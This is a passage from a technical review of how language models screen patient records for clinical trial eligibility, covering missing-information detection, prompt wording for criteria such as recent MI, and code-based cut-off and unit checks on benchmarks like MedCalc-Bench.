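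He and colleagues tested this directly on three datasets. The first consists mostly of synthetic patient summaries, and the other two come from the hospital databases MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. "Recognised" is the share of "not enough information" cases that the model labelled correctly. "False gaps" is the share of cases with a definite answer that the model wrongly labelled "not enough information".

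| Data | Cases with missing information | JEV recognised | Qwen Flash recognised | JEV false gaps | Qwen Flash false gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient summaries | 243 | 67.5% | 49.0% | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| MIMIC-III | 142 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | 30 | 96.7% | 83.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

The gap between the models is widest on MIMIC-III. When information was missing, Qwen Flash answered "not met" in about 75% of cases and "met" in about 15%. For example, one question asked whether a patient had had visual symptoms before admission. The note described only an examination in hospital, but Qwen Flash answered that the patient had had none.

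Despite its advantage, JEV wrongly reported facts as missing from the patient summaries about three times as often as Qwen Flash, and each such error sends a member of staff to look for a fact that is already there. JEV's probabilities are only a partial guide to which answers need checking. On MIMIC-III, 20 of the 172 answers that JEV rated at least 90% probable were wrong.

Letting Qwen Flash reason before answering did not solve the problem. On the patient summaries, it gave 19 more correct answers overall with reasoning, but six fewer correct answers of "not enough information". On MIMIC-IV, it gave one more correct answer overall, but five fewer correct answers of "not enough information".

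All 30 missing-information cases in the MIMIC-IV test came from one question about the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The question was whether the lowest recorded value was at or below 40%. These cases therefore measure whether a model notices that the value is missing, not how well it compares a value with 40%.

One case from MIMIC-III did involve a comparison. The record gave two sodium results, both below the cut-off in the question, and the correct answer was "not met". Qwen Flash answered "met" in one run and "not met" in another. The model returned only a label, so He and colleagues could not tell whether it had picked out the wrong number or compared the right one incorrectly. If it had also returned the sodium value it used, they could have located the mistake.

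Some newer systems do show what they could not find. TrialGPT 2.0, which Fang and colleagues described in September 2026, lists missing information for each trial separately from the reasons the patient may not fit. The researchers measured whether clinicians agreed with the recommended trials, so it is unclear how reliably the system identifies missing information.

### Splitting a record and accepting any "yes"

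The myocarditis study split long records and accepted a "yes" from any piece, so the risk of a false "yes" grew with the length of the record. With 20 pieces, a 2% error rate on each and independent errors, the share of patients without the condition who get at least one false "yes" is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

The system flags about a third of unaffected patients. In the n2c2 data, 9% of patients had a myocardial infarction (MI) in the past six months. Among 1,000 similar patients, 90 would have had one, and the system would wrongly flag about 300 of the other 910. Even if it found all 90, fewer than one in four flagged patients would have had a recent MI. Keeping false alarms to 5% of unaffected patients would require an error rate of about 0.26% per piece of the record.

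Real errors are rarely independent. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so one ambiguous phrase can cause several errors in the same record. The share of unaffected patients flagged could range from 2%, if the false answers all fell on the same patients, to 40%, if no patient received more than one. The estimate of 33% is therefore near the top of the possible range.

The n2c2 results could show little of this problem, because no patient had more than five notes. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per note, a patient with five notes would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm. GPT-4 wrongly passed 4% of the patients who did not meet the HbA1c criterion and 6% of those who did not meet the creatinine criterion.

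How to combine findings from different pieces of a record depends on the criterion. For "has ever had an MI", the program can accept a "yes" from any piece if someone then checks the passage behind it. For a current HbA1c, it should collect every result with its date and keep the newest. For "MI in the past six months", it should consider all mentions of an MI together, because the diagnosis and its date may be in different pieces. It can conclude that a record never mentions an MI only after the model has read every piece.

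### From single criteria to a whole patient

Errors also add up across criteria. The system that Callies and colleagues built reached 93% accuracy per criterion on n2c2. If its errors were independent, it would get all 13 criteria right for only about 39% of patients:

$$0.93^{13} \approx 0.39$$

The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult records. In *Cohort Discovery*, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report a smaller loss in a study of six stroke trials, where F1 fell from 0.91 for single criteria to 0.81 for whole trials. Callies and colleagues tried several ways of turning their system's answers into one verdict per patient, such as counting the failed criteria. None gave an acceptable balance between missed patients and false alarms, so staff still made the final decision.

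### The invented record in full

Suppose the woman "treated for ACS" four months ago has a record of 20 pieces, two of which mention MI. One, a note from two years ago, reads "no history of MI". The other, an emergency note from four months ago, reads "chest pain, rule out MI".

A model given only the first note may answer "not met", but that note is too old to cover the past six months. A model given only the second may answer "met", although "rule out MI" means that the doctor planned to test for a heart attack. If the program accepts any "met" answer, that one misreading is enough to mark the criterion as met. Together, the notes show that doctors suspected an MI four months ago and treated her for ACS, but not what the tests found. The answer is still "not enough information", but the screener can use the emergency note to identify which hospital visit to ask about.

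## Writing the definition and the cut-off into the prompt

The woman's emergency note includes the phrase "rule out MI", but a prompt that mentions only "MI in the past six months" doesn't specify whether a suspected MI counts. The prompt writer can specify this, and must also decide whether to add solved examples, request written reasoning or put several criteria in one question. Following some of the usual advice on these choices has lowered accuracy on clinical text.

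### Supplying the definition

The clearest evidence for putting a rule into the prompt comes from medical calculators. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,047 questions covering 55 calculators popular with doctors. Each question comes with a patient note, and the model has to recall the calculator's rule, find the right values in the note and work out the result.

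Of the 55 calculators, 36 are equations and 19 are scores that add up points, often by comparing values with cut-offs. Khandekar and colleagues describe one of the 19, the HEART score for chest pain, as giving two points to patients older than 65 and one point to those between 45 and 64. Read literally, this gives a 65-year-old no points, so even a careful summary of a rule can leave out a boundary value. A model's answer on any of the 19 scores counts as correct only if the total matches exactly.

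GPT-4 got 37.9% of the questions right when it wrote out its reasoning but had no rule to consult. Its first mistake was misremembering the rule in 57% of its wrong answers, taking the wrong value from the note in 30%, and miscalculating in 13%. GPT-4 also classified these errors, and its classifications matched a manual check 89% of the time.

In March 2026, Artus Krohn-Grimberghe tested open-book prompting on two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, this meant adding the formula or scoring table, with the expected units, to the prompt so that the models didn't have to recall the rule.

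| Model | Questions | No rule in the prompt | Rule in the prompt | Rule plus step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

The rule raised scores a lot, while the guidance made almost no difference. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because both models could run Python code, and GLM-4.6V may have done so without being asked, which would have raised its starting score.

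The supplied rules also came from the benchmark's own code. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), GPT-4 extracted the values for the original reference answers, and scripts then applied each rule. Where a calculator exists in several versions, the open-book model therefore received the version that the test expected. Its score may overstate its medical knowledge as a result, but a trial needs the model to apply the version it is given, because the trial's own definition decides who is eligible.

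Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in those scripts. Because of one misspelled variable, no patient with liver disease received the points for it. Another script gave four points instead of six for a blood urea value of exactly 70, which was a cut-off. A wrong rule in an open-book prompt would cause similar errors.

To estimate how high scores could go, Krohn-Grimberghe took the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with the rule and the guidance. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model with search and tools, solved 140 of them. Of the remaining 58, 19 seemed to have faulty reference answers or scoring, and 10 were ambiguous. This gives a range of about 95% to 97%:

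$$\frac{902+140}{1100} \approx 94.7\% \qquad \frac{902+140+19+10}{1100} \approx 97.4\%$$

Krohn-Grimberghe calls this an upper bound. No model achieved this score, because GPT-5.2-Thinking never attempted the 902 questions that GLM-4.6V had answered correctly. The calculation assumes GPT-5.2-Thinking would get them all right.

Krohn-Grimberghe argues from these results that the benchmark mainly tests whether models remember formulas and do arithmetic correctly, and only slightly tests how well they read patient notes. The open-book gain and GPT-4's earlier errors are good evidence for the point about formulas. That point still applies to newer models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) report in *Medmarks* an average of about 44% on MedCalc-Bench without tools. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) accepts that open-book access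 changes what a score means.

The claim that reading notes adds little difficulty is weaker. Krohn-Grimberghe puts the added difficulty at only 3 to 5 percentage points, but that figure depends on how MedCalc-Bench treats missing information. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, points out that the benchmark counts anything a note leaves out as absent or normal. Noticing that a fact is missing is one of the hardest parts of screening, and a model that follows this convention never has to do it.

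Wornow and colleagues also got better results on the trial criteria in the 2018 competition data when they replaced the organisers' short definitions with more precise wording. GPT-4's overall score rose from 0.85 to 0.93, and GPT-3.5's rose from 0.69 to 0.82. Improved medical content explains little of this gain, since the wording for recent MI and HbA1c hardly changed. The researchers had read a few training patients' records for each criterion, and most of what they added described how the labellers had applied the criteria. They told the model to be strict about advanced coronary disease, to be lenient about dietary supplements, and to assume that patients speak English and make their own decisions.

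Those last two defaults alone could matter a great deal, because the two criteria account for 156 of the 459 "met" labels in the test set. A model that answers "not met" whenever a criterion isn't mentioned would miss most of those 156.

Adding guidelines written for human labellers to the prompt can also help. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) reports that this made a model's disease labels more accurate, although the model still mixed up some categories. *SHREC* (2025), a study of models that sort patients by clinical definition, expresses more doubt about how much medical knowledge a prompt can supply.

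### Naming the look-alikes

As well as defining what counts, the prompt can list what does not count, and the best source for that list is the model's own mistakes. Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* to find patients who had recently lived in a care home. These patients are more likely to carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

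Their first prompt already had a definition. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the patient had been in a long-term care facility within the year before admission, and listed the kinds of facility that count, such as nursing homes and assisted living. On 1,017 notes from the University of Maryland's hospitals, the model missed 2 of 76 such patients and wrongly flagged 21 others. Fourteen of the 21 false positives fell into four groups, and each group has a counterpart for MI.

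| What the note described | False positives | Comparable trap for MI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent living or a retirement community for older people | 6 | unstable angina |
| A recommendation to move to a facility later | 3 | "rule out MI" |
| A need for help with daily activities | 3 | raised troponin with no diagnosis |
| An addiction clinic or recovery home | 2 | myocarditis |

Goodman and colleagues rewrote the prompt to specify which places and descriptions count as a care home and which do not. They tested it on 1,067 notes from Johns Hopkins Hospital that they had not used in the rewriting. The model correctly ruled out 96% of patients who were not from care homes, up from 93%, so false positives fell from about 70 to 41. It found 94% of care-home patients, down from 96%, which is one more missed patient out of 48.

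The real improvement may be larger. When the researchers reread the 41 remaining false positives, they found that the model had been right in 35 and the human reviewer wrong. They did not reread the false positives from the first prompt. If the same 35 notes were among them, the model's actual false positives fell from about 35 to 6.

The one extra missed patient doesn't prove that exclusions cause misses, but the risk is plausible. If the prompt excludes unstable angina, a model might dismiss a patient who had unstable angina in July and an MI in August. The exclusion should therefore apply to each episode rather than to the patient as a whole.

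Teams can also automate part of the rewriting. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a model drafts new rules, including a "do not apply when" list, from observed disagreements.

### One criterion at a time, or several

Asking about every criterion at once is cheaper because the model reads the record only once. Wornow and colleagues compared four arrangements with GPT-4 on the 13 criteria of the 2018 competition. The table gives the overall score and the average across criteria, which counts a rare criterion, such as recent MI, as much as a common one.

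| Criteria per question | Text per question | Overall score | Average across criteria | Cost for 86 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | whole record | 0.90 | 0.80 | $75 |
| All 13 | one note | 0.93 | 0.81 | $133 |
| One | whole record | 0.92 | 0.85 | $781 |
| One | one note | 0.92 | 0.82 | $1,022 |

When the prompt contained the whole record, asking about one criterion at a time raised both scores. GPT-3.5 improved more than GPT-4, going from 0.77 to 0.82 overall. When the prompt contained only one note, asking about the criteria separately made almost no difference.

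For MI the third arrangement looks best, because the criterion is rare and the diagnosis and its date may be in different notes. But the evidence is thin, because a few patients can shift the average for rare criteria. The costs are from January 2024, so their ratio is more informative than the amounts. A team with many simple criteria could reasonably ask about those together and ask separately about the few that are easily confused with something similar.

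### Solved examples

A worked example shows the model a record, a question and the correct answer. On MedCalc-Bench, adding one worked example for the same calculator raised GPT-4's accuracy from 37.9% to 50.9%. Its score on the three diagnostic calculators rose from 28% to 53%. The share of all answers that were wrong because the model recalled a rule incorrectly fell from 35% to 20%.

In the trial-matching test, adding one example to the prompt lowered GPT-4's overall score slightly, by 0.02 or 0.03, in three of the four arrangements and left it unchanged in the other. Wornow and colleagues suspect that the example crowded out the patient's own record. The example made prompts about 2.45 times as long in the arrangement they used most, and most of the added text was irrelevant clinical detail.

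Examples may help mainly by supplying a rule that the model lacks, which would explain these results. Each MedCalc-Bench example showed how to apply the relevant calculator. The trial-matching prompt already contained the definitions, so its example added little except format and noise.

Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, found that one prompting method raised some scores and lowered others on the same 36 textbook cases. The method gives the model three solved cases with reasoning, asks it to reason in the same way, and shuffles the answer options. When the solved cases were chosen for their similarity to the new one, GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%.

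The study used about 15 cases for the first task and 25 for the second, and few of its comparisons were statistically significant. Because it tested the techniques as a package, we also can't tell which ones helped or hurt. Similar cases did not consistently work better as examples than random ones.

When a criterion has a full written definition, a short invented line such as "'Rule out MI' alone: not enough information" is probably safer than a complete sample record, because it shows the distinction without adding another patient's history to the prompt.

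### Asking for written reasoning

Asking a model to "think step by step", perhaps the most common advice for writing prompts, lowered the average score of 82 out of 95 models on clinical text. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared a prompt that asked only for the answer with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning first, using 87 tasks built from clinical text in nine languages. With reasoning, GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and weaker models tended to lose more. The researchers tried four other wordings on four of the models and got the same result.

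The losses grew with the length of the reasoning, even compared with direct answers to the same questions. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained unusually many numbers, units and abbreviations for tests. Questions with many numbers may be harder, so this does not prove that reasoning about numbers causes errors. The expert who reviewed a sample also found past illnesses treated as current ones, a mistake that would lead a model to misapply a criterion such as "MI in the past six months".

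In a trial-matching study by Wornow and colleagues, asking for a written rationale made GPT-3.5 less accurate but made almost no difference to GPT-4, and may have helped it a little. When they removed the rationale, GPT-3.5 improved in all four arrangements, while GPT-4's overall score fell by 0.01 or 0.02 in three and rose by 0.01 in the fourth. They write that the rationale slightly reduced accuracy, but their table supports this only for GPT-3.5.

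Reasoning helped in other tests. It raised GPT-4's score on MedCalc-Bench from 20.8% to 37.9%, and Qwen3-8B compared vital signs far better with its reasoning mode on. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on medical benchmarks and found that versions with built-in reasoning usually beat those without it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also did better on nearly every benchmark at a higher reasoning setting. In the Ministral family, however, the reasoning versions scored lower on almost all of the benchmarks.

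Wu, Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with the reasoning mode both on and off, so their data can reconcile these findings. The table gives the models' average scores across the 87 tasks.

| Model | Mode off, answer only | Mode off, told to reason | Mode on, answer only | Mode on, told to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
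| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Built-in reasoning helped all five models. Adding an instruction to reason to the prompt hurt four of them when built-in reasoning was off and all five when it was on.

Training is a likely reason. Developers reward a reasoning model for reaching correct answers, so it learns which intermediate steps are useful. An instruction in the prompt doesn't teach this skill, and it adds text between the record and the answer, where a miscopied number can cause errors later. With reasoning mode on, the instruction makes the model write a second explanation after it has already reasoned. Longer replies may also break the required answer format more often, though the study did not measure how much of the loss came from that.

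A model needs intermediate steps to calculate a score with ten parts, but may not need them to find a diagnosis in a note. For screening, a sensible default is a model with built-in reasoning and a prompt that asks for a short structured answer. This setup still needs testing on the criterion in question, because in tests by He and colleagues, reasoning made Qwen Flash worse at recognising missing information.

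### Quoting the value and its unit

A prompt can require the model to quote the exact words from the record that support its answer and, for a measurement, to give the value, unit and date. The value would have helped to explain Qwen Flash's wrong answer about sodium. Goodman and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for supporting text and checked 117 of its explanations, including those where it disagreed with the human reviewers. They found that every quotation was accurate.

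However, the model could correctly quote a note about a retirement community and still wrongly count the community as a care home. A model can also take a real value from the wrong day. In one MedCalc-Bench note, a man's creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic visit and 2.0 mg/dL in the emergency department six days later. The question was about the emergency visit, but GLM-4.7 used the clinic value. Quoting the date with the value would make this mistake easy to spot.

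Software can check the quotation. Vera Zúñiga's program searched the note for each quoted phrase and treated the fact as unknown if the phrase was not there word for word. This catches invented evidence but not misread evidence. If a model quoted "rule out MI" as evidence that the patient had an MI, the quotation would pass because the phrase is in the note. None of these studies compared the same prompt with and without a required quotation, so the effect of the requirement on accuracy is unknown. The argument for requiring quotations is that people can check the answers faster.

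### Allowing "not enough information"

Vera Zúñiga measured what happens when a system treats missing facts as normal. The test used 1,200 invented emergency cases and six clinical scores, and in half of them the note was not enough to determine the patient's risk category. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts, and a program calculated the score.

The program put 99.4% of patients in the right category when it treated missing facts as "unknown" and asked a simulated clinician for those that mattered. When it treated missing facts as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it put 8.5% of patients in a category that was too low. Claude both wrote and read the notes, so the accuracy figures are probably too high, but assuming that missing facts are normal is dangerous either way.

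Real notes are missing even more information. Among 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, only 52% contained enough information to determine the category. For the HEART score, the share was 13%.

A missing fact does not always leave the category undecided. A HEART score of 0 to 3 means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk, and troponin contributes up to two points. A patient with no points from the other items can reach 2 at most, and so is at low risk whatever the troponin result. If the other items add up to two points, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 4, and the category can't be decided without the troponin result.

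Blood pressure criteria work the same way. Suppose a smudged scan hides the systolic number and leaves only the diastolic, 92. Under "at or above 140 systolic or 90 diastolic", the answer is still "met":

$$(\,? \ge 140)\ \text{or}\ (92 \ge 90) \;=\; \text{true}$$

If the scan shows only a systolic pressure of 138, the right answer is "not enough information", because the diastolic pressure could change the result. The prompt should reserve that answer for cases where the missing fact could make such a difference. Otherwise, a cautious model may send staff to look for facts that nobody needs. Vera Zúñiga applied this rule in code, and a model may follow it less reliably when it is given as an instruction.

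### Two prompts for the MI criterion

A weak prompt might read:

> Has this patient had a heart attack recently? Think step by step, then answer yes or no.

"Recently" has no limits, "heart attack" has no definition, and the model has to answer yes or no even when the record does not settle the question. An improved version for a patient screened on 5 December 2026 might read:

> Decide whether this patient had a myocardial infarction (MI) from 5 June to 5 December 2026, inclusive. MI means acute damage to heart muscle caused by a lack of blood flow or oxygen. Accept an MI that the treating doctors diagnosed under the 2018 or 2026 Universal Definition, including STEMI and NSTEMI. Accept "likely" and "confirmed" MIs, but not "presumed" ones. The following do not establish an MI on their own: unstable angina; "acute coronary syndrome" with no type given; raised troponin or myocardial injury;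 "possible MI" or "rule out MI"; an MI in a relative. Count the episode if it also has a diagnosis of MI. Answer "met" if the record shows an MI within these dates. Answer "not met" if a full medical history covering the whole period mentions no MI and no unresolved suspicion of one, or if doctors ruled out every suspected MI. Otherwise answer "not enough information". Return the answer, the exact words that support it, the date of the event, the date of the note, and any missing fact that could change the answer.

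The weak prompt could lead the model to answer "yes" for the woman in the invented record because she was "treated for ACS". The improved prompt should lead it to answer "not enough information", with the type of ACS as the missing fact. A blood pressure prompt would also require the value and unit.

Nobody has published a test of this whole prompt. The list of exclusions has the most direct support, because a similar list in the care-home study reduced false positives on notes from a second hospital. Better definitions improved trial matching overall, but the MI wording barely changed, so that result is not evidence about MI. The third answer has support from emergency risk scores, where a program handled the missing facts. No study has isolated the effect of exact dates, required quotations or the request for a missing fact. Broad evidence supports leaving out "think step by step", but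 it comes from averages over many tasks, not from tests of this criterion.

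## Letting code make the comparison

The model can find the blood pressure reading in the record, work out which number is systolic, and return the reading with its unit and date. Ordinary code can then convert the units, apply the cut-off and return the answer. A clinician can check the rule by reading a few lines of code.

### A function for 140/90

This Python function applies the criterion "systolic at least 140 or diastolic at least 90". `None` stands for a missing value.

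```python
def bp_criterion(systolic, diastolic):
    # both values in mmHg
    if systolic is not None and systolic >= 140:
        return "met"
    if diastolic is not None and diastolic >= 90:
        return "met"
    if systolic is None or diastolic is None:
        return "unknown"
    return "not met"
```

The order of the lines matters. The function first checks for a number that settles the question and only then checks whether anything is missing.

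| Systolic | Diastolic | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 89 | met |
| 139 | 90 | met |
| 139 | 89 | not met |
| 138 | missing | unknown |
| missing | 92 | met |

Code that used `>` instead of `>=` would return "not met" in the first two rows. Code that checked for missing values first would return "unknown" in the last row.

The comparison function does not choose which reading to use, so that step also needs code. If the criterion uses the mean of the two latest clinic readings, the model should return every clinic reading with its date, and the code should select the latest two and average them. The code should then compare the unrounded mean with the cut-off. Systolic readings of 139 and 140 have a mean of 139.5, which is below a cut-off of 140 but rounds up to it.

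### Converting units

The woman's troponin of 0.012 ng/mL needs one multiplication before the code can compare it with a limit in nanograms per litre:

$$0.012\ \text{ng/mL} \times 1000\ \text{mL/L} = 12\ \text{ng/L}$$

Her result is raised because it is above the women's limit of 10 ng/L used earlier. Code that skips the unit conversion compares 0.012 with 10 and returns "not raised" without an error message.

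The code should therefore accept only units on a short list and return "unknown" for any other. For troponin, ng/L and pg/mL are the same size, while ng/mL and µg/L are a thousand times larger. A plausibility check adds some protection. For example, it can flag a troponin of 0.012 ng/L, which is far below what hospital tests can measure. *LabFactory* (2026) checks both units and plausibility in its clinical calculators and has the model extract suspect values again.

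Some unit conversions depend on the substance. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that treats a creatinine of 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL. The correct figure is about 1.52 mg/dL. A trial that accepts patients at or below 1.5 mg/dL would exclude this patient, but code that rounded the figure to one decimal place before comparing it would include them.

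Code that looks correct can also give the wrong result, because Python stores most decimals only approximately. Some laboratories report haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as 0.29 and others as 29%. In Python, `0.29 * 100` gives 28.999999999999996, which fails a test for "at least 29". Python's exact decimal type avoids this.

### Four ways to supply the code

Someone, or some model, has to write the rule. Published systems do this in four ways.

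| Design | Who writes the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | programmers, in advance | has no function for a new rule |
| Code for each case | the model, for every patient | can make a new mistake each time |
| Code written once and reused | the model, once per rule | repeats any mistake for every patient |
| Formal rules | the model, translating each trial's criteria into logic | depends on the translation and on links between medical terms |

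*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed library with code written for each case. It tested two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, the test of 55 medical calculators. The model received the formula and the correct values, and either calculated the answer itself or wrote a program to do so.

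| Method | Cases | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates | all 1,100 | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Model writes a program | all 1,100 | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Model writes a program | 440 in the library | 84.2% | 98.6% |
| Fixed library | 440 in the library | 100% | 100% |

Writing a program raised the larger model's score by 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 14.6). The smaller model's gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance, and 6.7% of its attempts produced no valid answer. Another small model, Mistral-7B, did worse with programs than without.

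The programs still contained two kinds of error. The models added unnecessary unit conversions, and they sometimes chose the band next to the right one in scoring tables, which is a cut-off error made in code.

The library answered every case it covered correctly, but it held only 22 calculators, none of which were point scores, and it gave no answer for the other 660 cases. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a verified library where one exists, using generated programs elsewhere, and giving no answer where neither is trustworthy. With the larger model, using the library first and programs for the rest gave an accuracy of 91.1%.

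Without the formula and the correct values, the program method fell to 28.0% for the smaller model and 44.7% for the larger one. A model that can run code therefore still needs a written definition.

Wang, Xia and colleagues built MedRaC, a system that retrieves the formula and has the model write a program for each case, and they show which errors each step removes. They ran it on 940 MedCalc-Bench cases with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Another model classified the mistakes, and one answer could contain several.

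| Error | Step-by-step reasoning | Code only | Formula only | Formula and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Wrong value from the note | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Misread clinical meaning | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Code alone removed almost four-fifths of the arithmetic errors but only about a tenth of the unit errors. A program converts a unit correctly only if the model has written the conversion into it. Giving the model the formula, which includes its units, nearly halved the unit errors. Errors in reading the note fell least. These counts are approximate, because the model that classified the errors agreed with human experts only about three-quarters of the time on most error types.

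MedRaC helped less with point scores than with equations, and point scores are more like trial criteria. On equations, GPT-4o's accuracy was 64.4% with MedRaC and 54.2% with one worked example in the prompt. On point scores, it was 51.0% with MedRaC and 62.2% with the worked example. Wang, Xia and colleagues suggest that the example also shows how to turn a note into points, which a formula does not.

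### Writing the code once and reusing it

Zhong, Luo and colleagues avoid writing a new program for every patient. Their system, described in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (October 2026), works in four steps:

1. **Retrieve the rule.** The system searches medical calculator websites. A model turns what it finds into a specification with the inputs, formula, conditions and form of the answer. A schema lists each input with its type, allowed units and allowed categories.
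2. **Write and repair the tool.** GPT-5.5 writes a Python function from the specification. The system runs it on eight training examples with known inputs and answers, and returns any crashes or wrong results to GPT-5.5, which has up to four rounds to fix them.
3. **Extract the values.** Qwen3-8B, a small model with extra training for this task, reads the patient's note and fills in the schema. It also sees three solved examples.
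4. **Execute.** The stored function calculates the answer from the extracted values.

Building tools for all 55 calculators took 147 calls to GPT-5.5. After that, each patient took about 2.6 seconds, and only the small model read the notes. A hospital could run that model on its own computers and keep its records in-house.

The system answered 86.73% of the 1,100 test cases correctly. The same small model scored 62.73% when it did everything itself with one worked example in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues then changed one part at a time.

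| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.73% |
| Extraction model without extra training | 83.73% |
| No schema or solved examples | 79.18% |
| Tools written without retrieved rules or repair | 73.27% |
| No tools; trained model answers directly | 69.46% |

Training the extraction model further mattered least, so a team without training data could still get most of the benefit. The quality of the tool mattered far more. Even with perfect inputs, the tools GPT-5.5 wrote from memory were right in only 74% of cases, compared with 95% when it wrote them with retrieved rules and repair.

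The gain over stronger models is much less clear. Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it writes and runs its own code, and they do not treat the half-point difference as an advantage.

The small model extracted 97.47% of the values correctly. The calculators need about six values on average, so around 170 values were still wrong across the test. Extraction errors accounted for 80 of the 146 wrong answers. In one case, a patient took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but the model did not infer high cholesterol, so the HEART score came out as 4 instead of 5. Both scores fall in the same risk category.

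In the other 66 wrong answers, the values were right but the tool was wrong. One function converted doses between steroid drugs. It looked for the text "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", and since the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The same error can happen with heart diagnoses, because code that searches for "STEMI" first will find it inside "NSTEMI" and confuse the two, even if the model extracted the right one.

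The repair step cannot be relied on to catch such bugs. The system draws its eight examples at random, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these may not cover every branch or boundary. If 5% of cases fall on a particular boundary, the chance that all eight examples miss it is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66.$$

Someone should therefore write the boundary checks by hand, as in the blood pressure table above.

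The extraction prompt also needs to change before anyone uses it for trial screening. It instructs the model to answer "false" for any yes-or-no condition the note doesn't mention, which works for the benchmark but hides missing information.

### Making sure the right function runs

A correct function doesn't help if the model never calls it or calls a different one. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a library of 77 calculators and 2,268 cases. Some questions named the calculator, while others gave only a clinical aim, such as assessing the risks of stroke and bleeding, and needed several calculators. In 62 cases, one calculator required another's result as an input. Trial criteria can have this structure too, for example when a patient's kidney function has to be calculated from age, weight, sex and creatinine before it can be compared with the required minimum.

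With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, their system got 80.2% of scores right when the question named one calculator, but only 59.5% when the model had to choose several. It got 75.8% right on the chained cases, where MedRaC scored zero because it found no formula for any of them.

In the cases that needed several calculators, most of the listed errors came from finding or selecting the calculators. When the question named the calculator, selection errors almost disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were wrong values or wrong categories. Zhao and colleagues describe a manual review of 50 errors but list more than 2,000, so it is unclear how they classified most of them.

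Trial screening can avoid the selection problem because staff know in advance which rule each criterion needs. The surrounding program can ask the model for the values and then run the function itself, so the model cannot skip it.

Before running a calculator, Zhao and colleagues' system checks that every input is present and has the right type and unit and an allowed category. It then compares the inputs with the original note. If a check fails, the model extracts the value again. Removing these checks lowered the score on chained cases from 75.8% to 64.5%.

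### Asking for values instead of verdicts

Code can apply a cut-off correctly and still give the wrong answer if the model extracts the wrong value. For example, if the model returns a clinic reading from 19 months ago, the function will compare that old reading with the cut-off. How much code helps therefore depends on what the model has to extract.

*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) studied this on real reports from 255 patients at a German heart centre. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, calculated scores for stroke risk, bleeding risk and the risk of dying after heart surgery. The table gives the average agreement with expert cardiologists on the risk category, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

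| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model does everything | 0.32 |
| Model extracts with help from retrieved literature; code calculates | 0.39 |
| Model extracts with experts' instructions; code calculates | 0.78 |
| Scores in the treating doctors' notes | 0.31 |

Code calculated the final score in both the second and third methods, so it cannot explain the large gap between them. The gap came from the extraction instructions. Experts had defined each item and broken it into facts the model could find, such as laboratory values, dates and drugs.

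The bleeding score gives a point for hypertension only if systolic pressure is above 160, but models working alone often gave the point to patients whose hypertension was well controlled. Code would repeat this mistake if the model returned "hypertension: yes". If the model returns the systolic reading instead, the code can apply the cut-off of 160.

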